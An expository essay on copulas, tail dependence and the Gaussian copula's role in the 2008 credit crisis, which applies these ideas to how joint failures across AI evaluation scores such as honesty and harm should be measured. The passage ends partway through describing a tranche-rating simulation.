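# When each variable matches but their dependence does not: copula failures in credit and the evaluation of AI behaviour

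## Marginals, joint distributions and copulas

A statistical description of several variables has to cover how each variable behaves alone and which of their values occur together. A model can match every variable individually and still be wrong about the combinations. Copulas are the mathematical tool for separating the two. They became known outside statistics after 2008, when commentators blamed one of them, the Gaussian copula, for the losses of banks that had used it to estimate how many loans would default together.

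AI evaluation produces data of the same form. An evaluator scores transcripts of a system's conversations on several attributes, such as honesty, harm avoidance and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This gives a table with one row per transcript and one column per attribute. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, produces such a table by having one model hold simulated conversations with the model under test and a second model judge the transcripts. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions, most of them scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

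The obvious way to summarise a table like this is to average each column. Here is an invented example with five transcripts from each of two systems.

| Transcript | System A, honesty | System A, harm avoidance | System B, honesty | System B, harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
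| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Failure rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The bottom row is identical for the two systems, but system A gave a harmful answer and a dishonest one in the same conversation, which system B never did. If the dishonesty hides the harm, system A has the more serious problem, and the column averages don't show it.

The bottom row describes the marginal distributions, which are the distributions of each variable taken alone. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values. Two pass-or-fail attributes have four combinations, whose probabilities add up to one, so three numbers determine all four. Two of these are the attributes' separate failure rates, and the third is the joint failure rate, the share of transcripts that fail on both. The attributes are independent when the joint failure rate equals the product of the separate rates, so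 that learning of one failure does not change the probability of the other.

### How much the failure rates leave open

Suppose each of two attributes fails in 5% of transcripts. Joint failures cannot be more common than the rarer of the two failures, which puts a ceiling of 5% on them. They also cannot be negative, and a floor above zero appears only when the two rates add up to more than 100%, because then the failures no longer fit side by side without overlapping. In general, for failure rates p and q,

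max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q).

These are the Fréchet bounds, also known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Across a million conversations the range is wide.

| How the two attributes relate | Joint failure rate | Conversations with both failures | Conversations with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fail together | 0% | 0 | 100,000 |
| Independent | 0.25% | 2,500 | 97,500 |
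| Always fail together | 5% | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The last column moves in the opposite direction from the one before it. When failures coincide, more conversations have two failures, but fewer have any. Stronger dependence is therefore not always worse, but it is worse when the failures together do damage that they would not do separately.

Several recent papers on AI reliability start from these bounds. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, applies them to safety controls unless someone has demonstrated independence. If two controls fail 10% and 20% of the time, the chance that both fail is between 0 and 10%, compared with 2% if they were independent. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about memory. When a model retrieves each of several facts with a known average accuracy, the probability that it retrieves all of them can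 still vary considerably, depending on whether its errors fall in the same episodes.

The bounds are often too wide to use. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which studies AI agents built from several components, considers four components that each work 75% of the time. If the components were independent, all four would work in about 32% of runs. Without any assumption about their dependence, the guaranteed rate is zero. Both bounds are attainable, so the separate rates alone cannot tighten them, and any improvement requires data on the components running together. In the paper's test, measurements of pairs of components gave a guaranteed success rate of about 25%, and a certificate that used further joint measurements raised it to 41%.

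### Pearson and Kendall correlation

When scores have many possible values, the joint distribution is too large to write out in four cells, so people summarise it with a correlation. Five transcripts with invented scores between 0 and 1 show how two common correlations work.

| Transcript | Dishonesty score | Harm score | Dishonesty rank | Harm rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 | 3 |
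| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 |

Pearson correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. It measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and here it is 0.41. Kendall's rank correlation compares transcripts two at a time. A pair is concordant if the transcript with the higher dishonesty score also has the higher harm score, and discordant if it has the lower harm score. Kendall's correlation is the probability of a concordant pair minus the probability of a discordant one. Of the ten pairs in the table, seven are concordant and three are discordant, so Kendall's correlation is 0.40.

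The two numbers nearly agree, but only by luck. If the evaluator reports the logarithm of the harm score, Pearson correlation rises to 0.63, although the conversations are the same. Kendall's stays at 0.40 because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the transcripts. Pearson correlation is a natural measure for normally distributed variables and their close relatives. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999) traced a family of errors to people assuming its properties hold for data where they don't.

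Even Kendall's correlation does not determine the joint distribution of scores that can take many values. In *The Devil Is in the Tails*, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) drew 5,000 points from each of two distributions. Both distributions had standard normal marginals, a Pearson correlation of about 0.7 and a Kendall correlation of about 0.5. The first set of points formed an ellipse. The second formed a teardrop, with more points than the ellipse in the corner where both variables are very high. The marginals and the two correlations alone would not reveal this difference.

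### Sklar's theorem and the rank transform

The ellipse and the teardrop differ only in their copula. A copula is a joint distribution function whose marginals are all uniform between 0 and 1, so each variable is equally likely to take any value in that interval. Copulas are important because of a theorem that the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959, which has two directions.

Going from the parts to the whole: take any marginal distribution functions F and G, where F(x) is the probability of a value at or below x, and any copula C. Then

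H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

is a valid joint distribution with exactly those marginals. Going from the whole to the parts: for every joint distribution H there is a copula C that satisfies the same equation, and if the marginals are continuous there is only one. For continuous variables, then, marginals and copula are separate components. An analyst can replace one and keep the other, and a model can have the right marginals with the wrong copula. That is the exact form of a dependence failure.

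To find the copula of a set of continuous scores, one strips out the marginals by ranking:

1. Take one column and replace each score x with F(x), the share of the distribution at or below it. A score at the 90th percentile becomes 0.9, whatever its original units.
2. The new column is uniform. By construction a tenth of the values lie below 0.1 and half lie below 0.5, so the column has lost all information about how common high scores were.
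3. Do the same to every other column, and leave the rows intact. Each transcript keeps its own set of ranks.
4. The joint distribution of these ranks is the copula.

With real data F is unknown, so analysts usually estimate its value at each score as the score's rank divided by one more than the number of transcripts. Transcript 4 in the table above ranks fourth on dishonesty and fifth on harm, so it becomes the point (0.67, 0.83). If the two variables are independent, their copula is C(u, v) = uv. Lin (2026), in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation*, describes a continuous joint distribution as the combination of how each variable is distributed and how the variables are distributed together in percentile coordinates.

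### The Gaussian copula and its one-factor form

Run the rank transform on a multivariate normal distribution and the result is the Gaussian copula. For two variables it is

C(u, v) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v); ρ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹ its inverse, and Φ₂ the distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. Read from the inside out, the formula turns each rank back into the normal value that would have that rank, and then treats the pair as correlated normals. The original scores need not look normal at all. Only their dependence has to.

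With many variables, this copula needs a correlation for every pair. Petri's 38 dimensions make 703 pairs. The one-factor form cuts them to a single number by assuming that each attribute i has an unseen continuous score

Zᵢ = √ρ · V + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ.

V is a standard normal variable that all attributes share within a conversation. Each εᵢ is a standard normal variable specific to one attribute, and the εᵢ are independent of each other and of V. An attribute fails when its Zᵢ falls below the threshold Φ⁻¹(p), which makes its failure rate p. Any two of the unseen scores Zᵢ have correlation ρ, called the latent correlation. In an evaluation, V might represent how strongly the scenario pushes the model toward failure, with lower values for stronger pushes.

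If V is known, the only randomness left is private, so the failures become independent of each other. The probability that an attribute fails given V is

p(V) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · V) / √(1 − ρ) ).

*Saddlepoint methods in portfolio theory* (2012) has the same formula with β in place of √ρ. With a failure rate of 5% and a latent correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the following.

| Shared variable V | One given attribute fails | Two given attributes both fail |
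|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.04% | below 0.0001% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| −1 | 9.2% | 0.9% |
| −2 | 37% | 14% |
| Average over all values of V | 5% | 1.22% |

The average joint failure rate of 1.22% is almost five times what independence would give, and it comes disproportionately from a few bad conversations, such as the roughly 2.3% in which V falls below −2. The model is this simple because it assumes that every pair of attributes has the same correlation. Donnelly and Embrechts call that assumption tenuous even where the model is standard practice. It looks no safer for AI behaviour, since there is little reason to think that honesty and sycophancy are linked exactly as strongly as honesty and cooperation with cyberattacks.

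### Why pass-or-fail data do not determine a copula

Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only when the marginals are continuous, and most evaluation scores are not. *A Primer on Copulas for Count Data* (Genest and Nešlehová, 2007) describes the problems this causes. Ranking works because it spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1, but in a pass-or-fail column with a 5% failure rate, 95% of the transcripts tie for the same rank. If two attributes each have that failure rate, the data determine their copula at only one interior point, (0.95, 0.95), where its value must equal the share of transcripts that pass on both. Any copula with that value at that point reproduces the pass-or-fail table exactly.

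In an example from their paper, two attributes each fail half the time, independently. The independence copula produces this pass-or-fail table, but so does a copula under which the two ranks are exactly equal in half of all cases and exactly opposite in the other half, even though the unseen scores are then far from independent.

Genest and Nešlehová also calculated how much the compatible copulas can differ in Kendall's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. For two pass-or-fail variables, the range of possible values is always at least 1 wide. In the running example, where two attributes each fail 5% of the time independently, their formula gives a range of −0.99 to 0.99, so the table is compatible with nearly any strength of dependence between the underlying scores.

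Scores from 1 to 10 help somewhat. Two columns of such scores determine the copula at 81 interior points instead of one, but not between them. If 90% of transcripts get the best score in each column, all 81 points lie where both ranks are 0.9 or higher, though this is the end of the scale an evaluator cares about.

Statisticians disagree about what to conclude from this. Genest and Nešlehová regard copula models of discrete data as valid and useful for simulation, but with parameters that need careful interpretation. In *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, Geenens (2019) thinks it futile to name a copula family, because any common family can be adjusted to pass through the one point that the data determine. He would instead describe a two-by-two table with its odds ratio, which is the share failing both times the share passing both, divided by the product of the two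 shares that fail one and pass the other. Rescaling the table's rows or columns changes the failure rates but not the odds ratio, and the odds ratio and the two failure rates together determine the whole table. Lin extends the idea to any number of yes-or-no variables, provided that every combination has a nonzero probability. Describing the dependence among N attributes takes 2ᴺ − N − 1 numbers, so three attributes need four, one for each pair and one for all three together. *The empirical discrete copula process* (2025) gives the statistical theory for estimating such discrete copulas from data.

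For evaluation, Geenens seems right about describing a table we already have. We can count the joint failure rate from the table, and fitting a Gaussian copula adds nothing to it. A copula family is useful for extrapolating beyond the table, for instance to a stricter definition of failure than the judge applied, but the choice of family is then an assumption that we cannot test with the table.

### Latent and indicator correlation

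Pass-or-fail data also give rise to two different numbers that both go by the name of correlation. The indicator correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between columns coded 0 and 1, which statisticians also call the phi coefficient. The latent correlation is the ρ of the Gaussian model, the correlation between the unseen scores behind the outcomes. For two attributes with the same failure rate p the conversion is

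indicator correlation = ( Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(p), Φ⁻¹(p); ρ) − p² ) / ( p(1 − p) ),

as *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) writes it. The first term on top is the joint failure rate, and p² is what that rate would be under independence. Holding the latent correlation at 0.5 and making failures rarer gives these values:

| Failure rate of each attribute | Joint failures per million if independent | Joint failures per million at latent correlation 0.5 | Indicator correlation |
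|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250,000 | 333,000 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 12,200 | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 500 | 0.09 |

Down the table, the indicator correlation shrinks toward zero, while joint failures go from a third more common than independence would predict to 20 times as common. An evaluator would make a serious mistake by calling two rare failures practically unrelated because their indicator correlation is 0.09.

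The indicator correlation can be well below the latent correlation even when failures are common. *smartcor* (2026), which describes software for choosing between correlation measures, simulated samples of 500 observations with a latent correlation of 0.8 and split each variable into two equal groups. The indicator correlation averaged 0.59. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, found a wider gap in records of a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, where 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, against 19 of 158 unvaccinated ones. The indicator correlation between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, while the estimated latent correlation is 0.61. They also show that unequal rates cap the indicator correlation below 1. If one attribute fails in 5% of transcripts and another in 1%, the indicator correlation can be at most 0.44, which it reaches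 when every transcript in the 1% is also among the 5%.

A tetrachoric correlation is an estimate of the latent correlation from yes-or-no data. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) computes it for language models' right and wrong answers to pairs of test questions. The share of wrong answers to each question sets that question's threshold. A search then finds the value of ρ at which the Gaussian model best reproduces the counts of the four right/wrong combinations.

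The tetrachoric estimate is accurate if the unseen scores are jointly normal, but that assumption cannot be tested with a single two-by-two table. The table contains three free numbers and the model has three parameters, two thresholds and one correlation, so it fits nearly every table exactly, including tables produced by a different process. Suppose two attributes each fail in 5% of transcripts and fail together in 1.22%, which gives a tetrachoric correlation of 0.5. If the evaluator tightens the definition of failure so that each attribute fails in only 0.5% of transcripts, the Gaussian copula predicts about 500 joint failures per million transcripts. Other copulas that fit the original table equally well predict anywhere from 0 to 5,000.

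## Tail dependence

Two copulas can give similar probabilities that ordinary failures occur together but very different probabilities for rare ones. To compare them, statisticians restrict the definition of failure to increasingly extreme outcomes and calculate the probability that one variable fails given that the other does. The tail dependence coefficients are the limits of this probability.

Suppose an evaluator scores transcripts for dishonesty (X) and harm (Y), with high scores being bad, and let F and G be the two distribution functions. Among the transcripts above the 99th percentile for dishonesty, some share are also above the 99th percentile for harm. The evaluator can repeat the calculation at the 99.9th percentile, the 99.99th and so on. The value that the share approaches is the upper tail dependence coefficient:

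upper coefficient = lim P(Y > G⁻¹(q) | X > F⁻¹(q)) as q → 1.

The lower coefficient does the same for low values:

lower coefficient = lim P(Y ≤ G⁻¹(u) | X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) as u → 0.

Both lie between 0 and 1. If a coefficient is 0, statisticians call the variables asymptotically independent in that tail.

The tail dependence coefficients do not depend on the marginals, because each threshold is a percentile. Only the ranks matter, and these are uniform for any continuous scores. Both ranks are at or below u with probability C(u, u), so the lower coefficient is the limit of C(u, u)/u as u approaches 0. Both ranks exceed q with probability 1 − 2q + C(q, q), so the upper coefficient is the limit of (1 − 2q + C(q, q))/(1 − q) as q approaches 1. If a judge becomes harsher but keeps the transcripts in the same order, neither coefficient changes. With a threshold in absolute units, such as "both scores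 above 8", the result would depend on the marginals.

### Four copulas with the same rank correlation

A Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.5 has a Kendall correlation of exactly 1/3. Student t, Gumbel and Clayton copulas can have the same value, so we can compare the tails of all four at a fixed rank correlation.

For the Gaussian copula, both coefficients are 0 at any correlation below 1. Suppose X equals a high value h on the normal scale. Then Y is normal with mean ρh and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). To reach h, Y has to exceed its mean by (1 − ρ)h, and this gap widens as h grows while the standard deviation stays the same. With ρ = 0.5, the gap is 1.2 standard deviations when h is 2 and 2.3 when h is 4. The probability that Y reaches h therefore approaches 0 as h grows. The statistician Masaaki Sibuya published a proof in 1960, and Embrechts and colleagues pointed the property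 out to risk managers in 1999.

The t copula comes from the multivariate t distribution, which one can build by drawing correlated normal values and dividing them all by the same random number. When this number is close to zero, all the values become extreme at once. A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how often that happens, and lower values of ν make it more frequent. Here too Y has to clear a gap that grows with h, but its spread grows in proportion, so the gap settles at a fixed number of spreads. Lecture notes from TU Graz (2020) give the coefficient, which is the same in both tails:

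coefficient = 2 · P(T > √(ν + 1) · √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T has a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5 the threshold is 1.29, which T exceeds with probability 0.127, so the coefficient is 0.25. However rare the failures become, about a quarter of the transcripts that fail on one attribute will fail on the other.

The Gumbel copula has a parameter θ of at least 1, and on the diagonal it is C(q, q) = q^a, where a = 2^(1/θ). Near q = 1, q^a is approximately 1 − a(1 − q). Substituting this into 1 − 2q + C(q, q) and dividing by 1 − q gives 2 − a, so the upper coefficient is 2 − 2^(1/θ). A Kendall correlation of 1/3 requires θ = 1.5, which gives an upper coefficient of 2 − 1.587 = 0.41. The lower coefficient is 0.

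The Clayton copula, by contrast, has tail dependence only in the lower tail. Its formula, for θ above 0, is C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), so C(u, u)/u = (2 − u^θ)^(−1/θ). As u approaches 0, this ratio approaches 2^(−1/θ), which is the lower tail coefficient. A Kendall correlation of 1/3 corresponds to θ = 1, which gives a coefficient of 0.50.

Because these last two copulas are asymmetric, the direction of the scale matters. High Petri scores are bad, so failures lie in the upper tail. A Clayton copula fitted to the scores as they stand would have no tail dependence where the failures are. If both scales were reversed first, all of its tail dependence would be where the failures are.

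### The Gaussian and Gumbel samples compared

Donnelly and Embrechts plotted 5,000 points from a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.7, which form the ellipse, and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula with θ = 2, which form the teardrop. The two samples differ far more in their counts of joint extremes than in their correlations. The last two columns of the table give the exact expected counts, calculated from the formulas.

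| Event | Gaussian points | Gumbel points | Gaussian, expected | Gumbel, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both variables above 2 | 43 | 70 | 37 | 67 |
| Both variables above 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

A count of one point against five is weak evidence on its own, since another pair of samples could easily give two against three. In expectation, though, the Gumbel copula produces 1.8 times as many joint extremes beyond 2 and 3.4 times as many beyond 3, so the difference is real and grows further into the tail.

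If one variable exceeds 2, the other also exceeds 2 with probability 32% under the Gaussian copula and 59% under the Gumbel. At a threshold of 3, the Gaussian probability falls to 17%, while the Gumbel probability is still 59%, its limiting value. Donnelly and Embrechts use this comparison to argue that the Gaussian copula's zero tail dependence coefficient matters in practice. They are right, but the important figures in the comparison are the 32% and the 17%, and neither is a tail dependence coefficient.

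### Dependence at a finite threshold

Evaluators work with finite thresholds, such as the worst 1% of transcripts or the worst one in 10,000, and the useful quantity at these thresholds is the conditional exceedance probability. At level u, this is the probability that one attribute's score is in its worst fraction u, given that the other attribute's score is in its own worst fraction u. It equals the joint failure rate divided by u. In the earlier example, two attributes each fail in 5% of transcripts and fail together in 1.22%, so the conditional exceedance probability is 24%.

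The table gives this probability for the four copulas above, all with a Kendall correlation of 1/3, and for a Gaussian copula with a much higher correlation.

| Copula | u = 5% | u = 0.5% | u = 0.05% | u = 0.005% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 24.4% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 0 |
| Student t, ν = 4, ρ = 0.5 | 33.9% | 27.7% | 26.0% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
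| Gumbel (upper tail) | 43.6% | 41.5% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Clayton (lower tail) | 51.3% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.9 | 63.7% | 50.8% | 41.6% | 34.5% | 0 |

At the 0.05% level, a million conversations contain 500 failures on each attribute. The number of conversations expected to contain both failures is 21 under the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5, 130 under the t copula and 250 under the Clayton copula.

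But the Gaussian rows are also far from independence. With ρ = 0.5, joint failures at the 0.005% level are still about 360 times as common as under independence. The coefficient is 0 because the conditional probability tends to 0, but it does so far more slowly than it would for independent variables. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* makes the same distinction, noting that the term linking the two variables in the Gaussian density does not become negligible at the extremes.

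A second number captures how quickly the dependence fades. De Carvalho and Ramos (2012), in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, review a model by the statisticians Ledford and Tawn in which the probability that both variables are among their worst u behaves like

u^(1/η)

multiplied by a factor that changes only slowly with u. Here η is the Ledford–Tawn coefficient. The literature often calls it "the coefficient of tail dependence", which invites confusion with the two limits defined above. With η = 1/2 the joint probability shrinks like u², as it does for independent variables. If η = 1 and the slowly changing factor settles at a positive constant, the joint probability shrinks only as fast as u itself, and the variables are tail dependent. Values between 1/2 and 1 describe extremes that coincide more often than chance would produce but separate in the end.

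For the Gaussian copula, η = (1 + ρ)/2. Roughly, this is because the chance that one normal variable exceeds h shrinks like exp(−h²/2), while the joint density at the point where both equal h shrinks like exp(−h²/(1 + ρ)). The second expression is the first raised to the power 2/(1 + ρ), which is 1/η.

Dividing the joint probability by u gives a conditional probability that shrinks like u^((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)). With ρ = 0.5 the exponent is 1/3, so making failures ten times rarer should divide the conditional probability by about 2.2. The ratios in the table are 2.3 to 2.5 because the slowly changing factor also falls. With ρ = 0.9 the exponent is only 1/19, and at a level of one in a million, a failure on one attribute still comes with a failure on the other 26% of the time. That is slightly more often than under the t copula with ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, even though the t copula's coefficient is positive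 and the Gaussian copula's is zero. Ranking these two copulas by their coefficients therefore gives the wrong order at every level down to one in a million.

*The joint distribution of stock returns is not elliptical* (2010) proposes plotting C(p, p) minus its value under a Gaussian copula, for every level p instead of a single one. With suitable scaling, the two ends of the plot approach the tail dependence coefficients, because those of the Gaussian copula are zero. The middle shows where real data depart from the Gaussian pattern at levels that actually occur.

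All these quantities apply the same percentile to both variables, which can hide dependence. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose every transcript among the worst 0.5% for one attribute is also among the worst 2% for the other, but only a quarter of those in the worst 1% for one are in the worst 1% for the other. An evaluator who used equal thresholds would miss most of the link. The paper proves that this cannot happen for a Gaussian copula with positive correlation, because equal thresholds already capture its strongest tail dependence.

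### Wrong strength and wrong shape

People who blame "the Gaussian copula" for a bad forecast may mean that the modeller used the wrong correlation, which is an error in the strength of dependence, or the wrong copula family, which is an error in the shape of dependence. Here are the conditional exceedance probabilities for three possible models of two attributes.

| Model | u = 5% | u = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
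| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 24% | 4% |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.64 | 34% | 10% |
| Student t, ν = 4, ρ = 0.5 | 34% | 26% |

Suppose the true dependence is Gaussian with ρ = 0.64 and an evaluator assumes ρ = 0.5. Her forecasts are too low at both levels, but she has the right copula family, so correcting ρ fixes them at every level. She can estimate the correct ρ from data on common failures alone.

Suppose the t copula is the true one. An evaluator who fits a Gaussian copula to failures at the 5% level will get ρ = 0.64 and match the data at that level perfectly, but the same model understates joint failures at the 0.05% level by a factor of 2.7. No single correlation fits every level, because a Gaussian copula would need 0.64 at the 5% level, 0.75 at 0.5%, 0.82 at 0.05% and 0.86 at 0.005%. A fitted correlation that keeps rising as the threshold tightens is therefore a sign that the Gaussian copula has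 the wrong shape.

Credit markets showed a similar symptom. Banks divided the losses on a pool of loans into layers called tranches, which absorb the losses in a fixed order. For each tranche, traders worked out the correlation at which the Gaussian model reproduced the tranche's market price. This correlation should have been the same for every tranche, since it describes the whole pool, but Donnelly and Embrechts report that it differed, and that for some tranches no correlation reproduced the price. A copula of the wrong shape could explain this, but so could loans that are not all equally correlated, or an extra return that investors demand for bearing rare losses.

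An error in the strength of dependence can also be hard to handle, because underestimating correlation does not always make a forecast too optimistic. Donnelly and Embrechts calculated expected losses for a pool of 125 bonds as the correlation between defaults rises. The tranche that absorbs the first three defaults loses less, because years with no defaults become more common, while the tranche that absorbs the seventh to ninth loses more. The tranche for the fourth to sixth defaults loses more if each bond has a 1% chance of defaulting and less if the chance is 4%. The direction of the error therefore depends on how many failures it takes to cause damage.

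The copula's shape matters more the further the evaluator extrapolates into the tail. At the 5% level, switching from the Gaussian to the t copula at ρ = 0.5 has the same effect as raising the Gaussian correlation by 0.14, which is well within the uncertainty of many estimates. At the 0.05% level, the equivalent increase is 0.32.

The t copula isn't automatically the safer choice. It builds in a positive tail dependence coefficient, but de Carvalho and Ramos note that asymptotic independence is often found in real data. If severe failures are asymptotically independent, a t copula will predict too many joint ones. Heffernan (2000), in *A directory of coefficients of tail dependence*, calculated η for a wide range of two-variable distributions and found that many of the commonly used ones allow little flexibility in the limit. An analyst who picks one of those has largely fixed the form of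 tail dependence before seeing any data, and even thousands of transcripts may contain too few joint failures to correct the choice.

### Where correlation and joint extremes come apart

Two attributes can be strongly correlated even when their extremes are nearly independent, and closer to independent than under the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.9. This happens in the upper tail of a Clayton copula with θ = 8. Its Kendall correlation is 0.8, so nine out of ten pairs of transcripts are in the same order on both attributes. Yet only 4.3% of the transcripts in the worst 0.5% on one attribute are also in the worst 0.5% on the other, and for the worst 0.05% the overlap is 0.45%. Dishonesty and sycophancy would follow this pattern if mild flattery usually came with mild inaccuracy but severe cases of each had separate causes. An evaluator who saw the correlation of 0.8 might drop one of the two scores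 as redundant and then miss most of the severe failures on it.

In the opposite case, the overall correlation is negligible but the extremes can still coincide. A t copula with ν = 4 and ρ = 0 has a Kendall correlation of 0 but a tail dependence coefficient of 0.08. When the shared divisor is small, it makes both values large but does not affect their signs. Joint extremes in opposite directions are therefore as common as those in the same direction, and the two kinds cancel out in the correlation.

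A single rare fault can produce a far larger gap. Suppose a user's attack breaks a model's safeguards in one conversation out of 1,000, and these conversations receive the worst 0.1% of scores on both dishonesty and harm. In all other conversations, the two scores are independent. The Kendall correlation is then 0.002, too small to notice. The conditional exceedance probability is 6.8% at the 5% level, close to the 5% that independence would give, but it rises to 10.8% at the 1% level and 100% at the 0.1% level.

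The tail dependence coefficient in this example depends instead on how the scores are ordered within the broken conversations. It is 1 if ranking those conversations by dishonesty gives the same order as ranking them by harm, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. At the 0.1% level, both versions produce the same failures in the same conversations, so the coefficient would be irrelevant to deciding whether to release the model. It becomes relevant when something keeps pushing the threshold outward, as training does when it drives a reward model's scores ever higher.

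The coefficient is even less useful when scores are bounded. The worst score on Petri's scale is 10, so the strictest definition of failure is a 10 on both dimensions, and the evaluator can count how often that happens. A limit beyond that point exists only for the unobserved continuous scores that a model assumes. The conditional exceedance probability at a few stated levels, reported with the number of transcripts behind each, is therefore more useful in an evaluation report.

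## Default correlation and the credit crisis

In the years before 2008, banks sold securities whose safety depended on how many borrowers would default together, and rating agencies graded them with Gaussian copula models. Many securities with the top grade later collapsed. The models were wrong about both the individual loans and the dependence between them, contrary to a popular account that only the dependence was wrong. The agencies also often gave grades that their own models did not support.

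### Pools and tranches

A bank that securitises loans puts them into a pool and sells investors claims on the pool's payments. If all claims are equal, each is as risky as the average loan. The bank can instead divide the claims into ranked tranches. Losses hit the junior tranche first, then the mezzanine tranche once the junior one is worthless, and finally the senior tranche. Securities built this way from bonds or loans are called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs.

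Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use two bonds to show how dependence affects default risk. Each bond has a 10% probability of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A junior claim on the pair pays $1 only if both bonds survive, and a senior claim pays $1 unless both default. The senior claim's default probability is therefore 1% if the bonds default independently and 10% if they always default together. Between these cases, it is 1% plus 9% times the correlation between the two bonds' default indicators, which credit analysts call default correlation. A default correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8%.

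The junior claim's probability of default, by contrast, falls from 19% when the bonds are independent to 10% when they always default together. Higher correlation shifts expected loss from the junior claim to the senior one without changing the expected loss on the pool.

Larger pools make safer senior claims. With three independent bonds, the most senior of three claims defaults 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the most junior one 27.1%. Banks could also repeat the process on the tranches that were hard to sell. In the two-bond example, a bank can combine the junior claim with an identical one from another pool and issue two new ranked claims. If the pools are independent, the new senior claim defaults with probability 19% × 19% = 3.6%, so a claim made entirely of junior claims looks safer than the original bonds. If the two junior claims always defaulted together, the new senior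 claim would default 19% of the time.

A CDO-squared is a CDO made of other CDOs' tranches. CDOs built from mortgage-backed securities are effectively the same thing, because those securities are usually tranches of a mortgage pool. Coval and colleagues cite Moody's figures showing that the share of CDOs with such structured collateral rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

### Li's model of default times

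To rate or price a tranche, an analyst needs the joint distribution of defaults in the pool. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, trace the first Gaussian model of this kind in finance to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who developed it between 1987 and 1991. He assumed that the asset values of all borrowers were correlated normal variables, and derived the distribution of losses on a very large pool. J.P. Morgan's credit-risk system CreditMetrics (1997) used the same framework. Both models covered a single period and represented only whether each borrower defaulted during it.

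David X. Li, a statistician at a Canadian bank, wanted to know when borrowers would default. He treated a company's default like a death and used copulas, a method he took from actuaries who were valuing annuities for married couples. The death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying, and using copulas to account for this had lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%.

Li (1999), in *On Default Correlation*, gives each borrower i a random time until default, Tᵢ, with distribution function Fᵢ. He derives each Fᵢ from market information such as the prices of the borrower's bonds, and then joins them with a copula:

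P(T₁ ≤ t₁, …, Tₙ ≤ tₙ) = C(F₁(t₁), …, Fₙ(tₙ)).

This is Sklar's theorem in the direction from parts to whole, and it works with any copula. Donnelly and Embrechts point out that Li used the Gaussian copula only as an example, although "the Li model" came to mean that choice. With a Gaussian copula, an analyst simulates one scenario as follows:

1. Draw a set of correlated standard normal values, one for each borrower.
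2. Convert each value to its rank between 0 and 1. A draw of −1.645 becomes 0.05.
3. Find the time by which the borrower defaults with that probability. For a company that defaults at a constant rate of 1% a year, F(t) = 1 − exp(−0.01t), and the rank 0.05 corresponds to 5.1 years. At 4% a year, the same draw gives 1.3 years.
4. Apply the resulting losses to the tranches in order of priority.

Repeating this many thousands of times gives the distribution of losses on every tranche. The method is convenient because it separates the marginals from the copula, but this also means that the copula cannot correct a bad Fᵢ, so if the market underestimates every borrower's risk, the model will underestimate it too.

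### A simulation of tranche ratings

To test how sensitive ratings are to the inputs, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half its face value if it defaulted. The researchers report a default correlation of 0.20 within each pool and assume that different pools are independent. In each pool, the junior tranche took losses up to 6% of the pool, the mezzanine tranche those from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche the rest. A CDO-squared with the same three layers held the 40 mezzanine tranches. The researchers then rated every tranche by comparing its simulated default probability with the historical default rates of rated corporate bonds.

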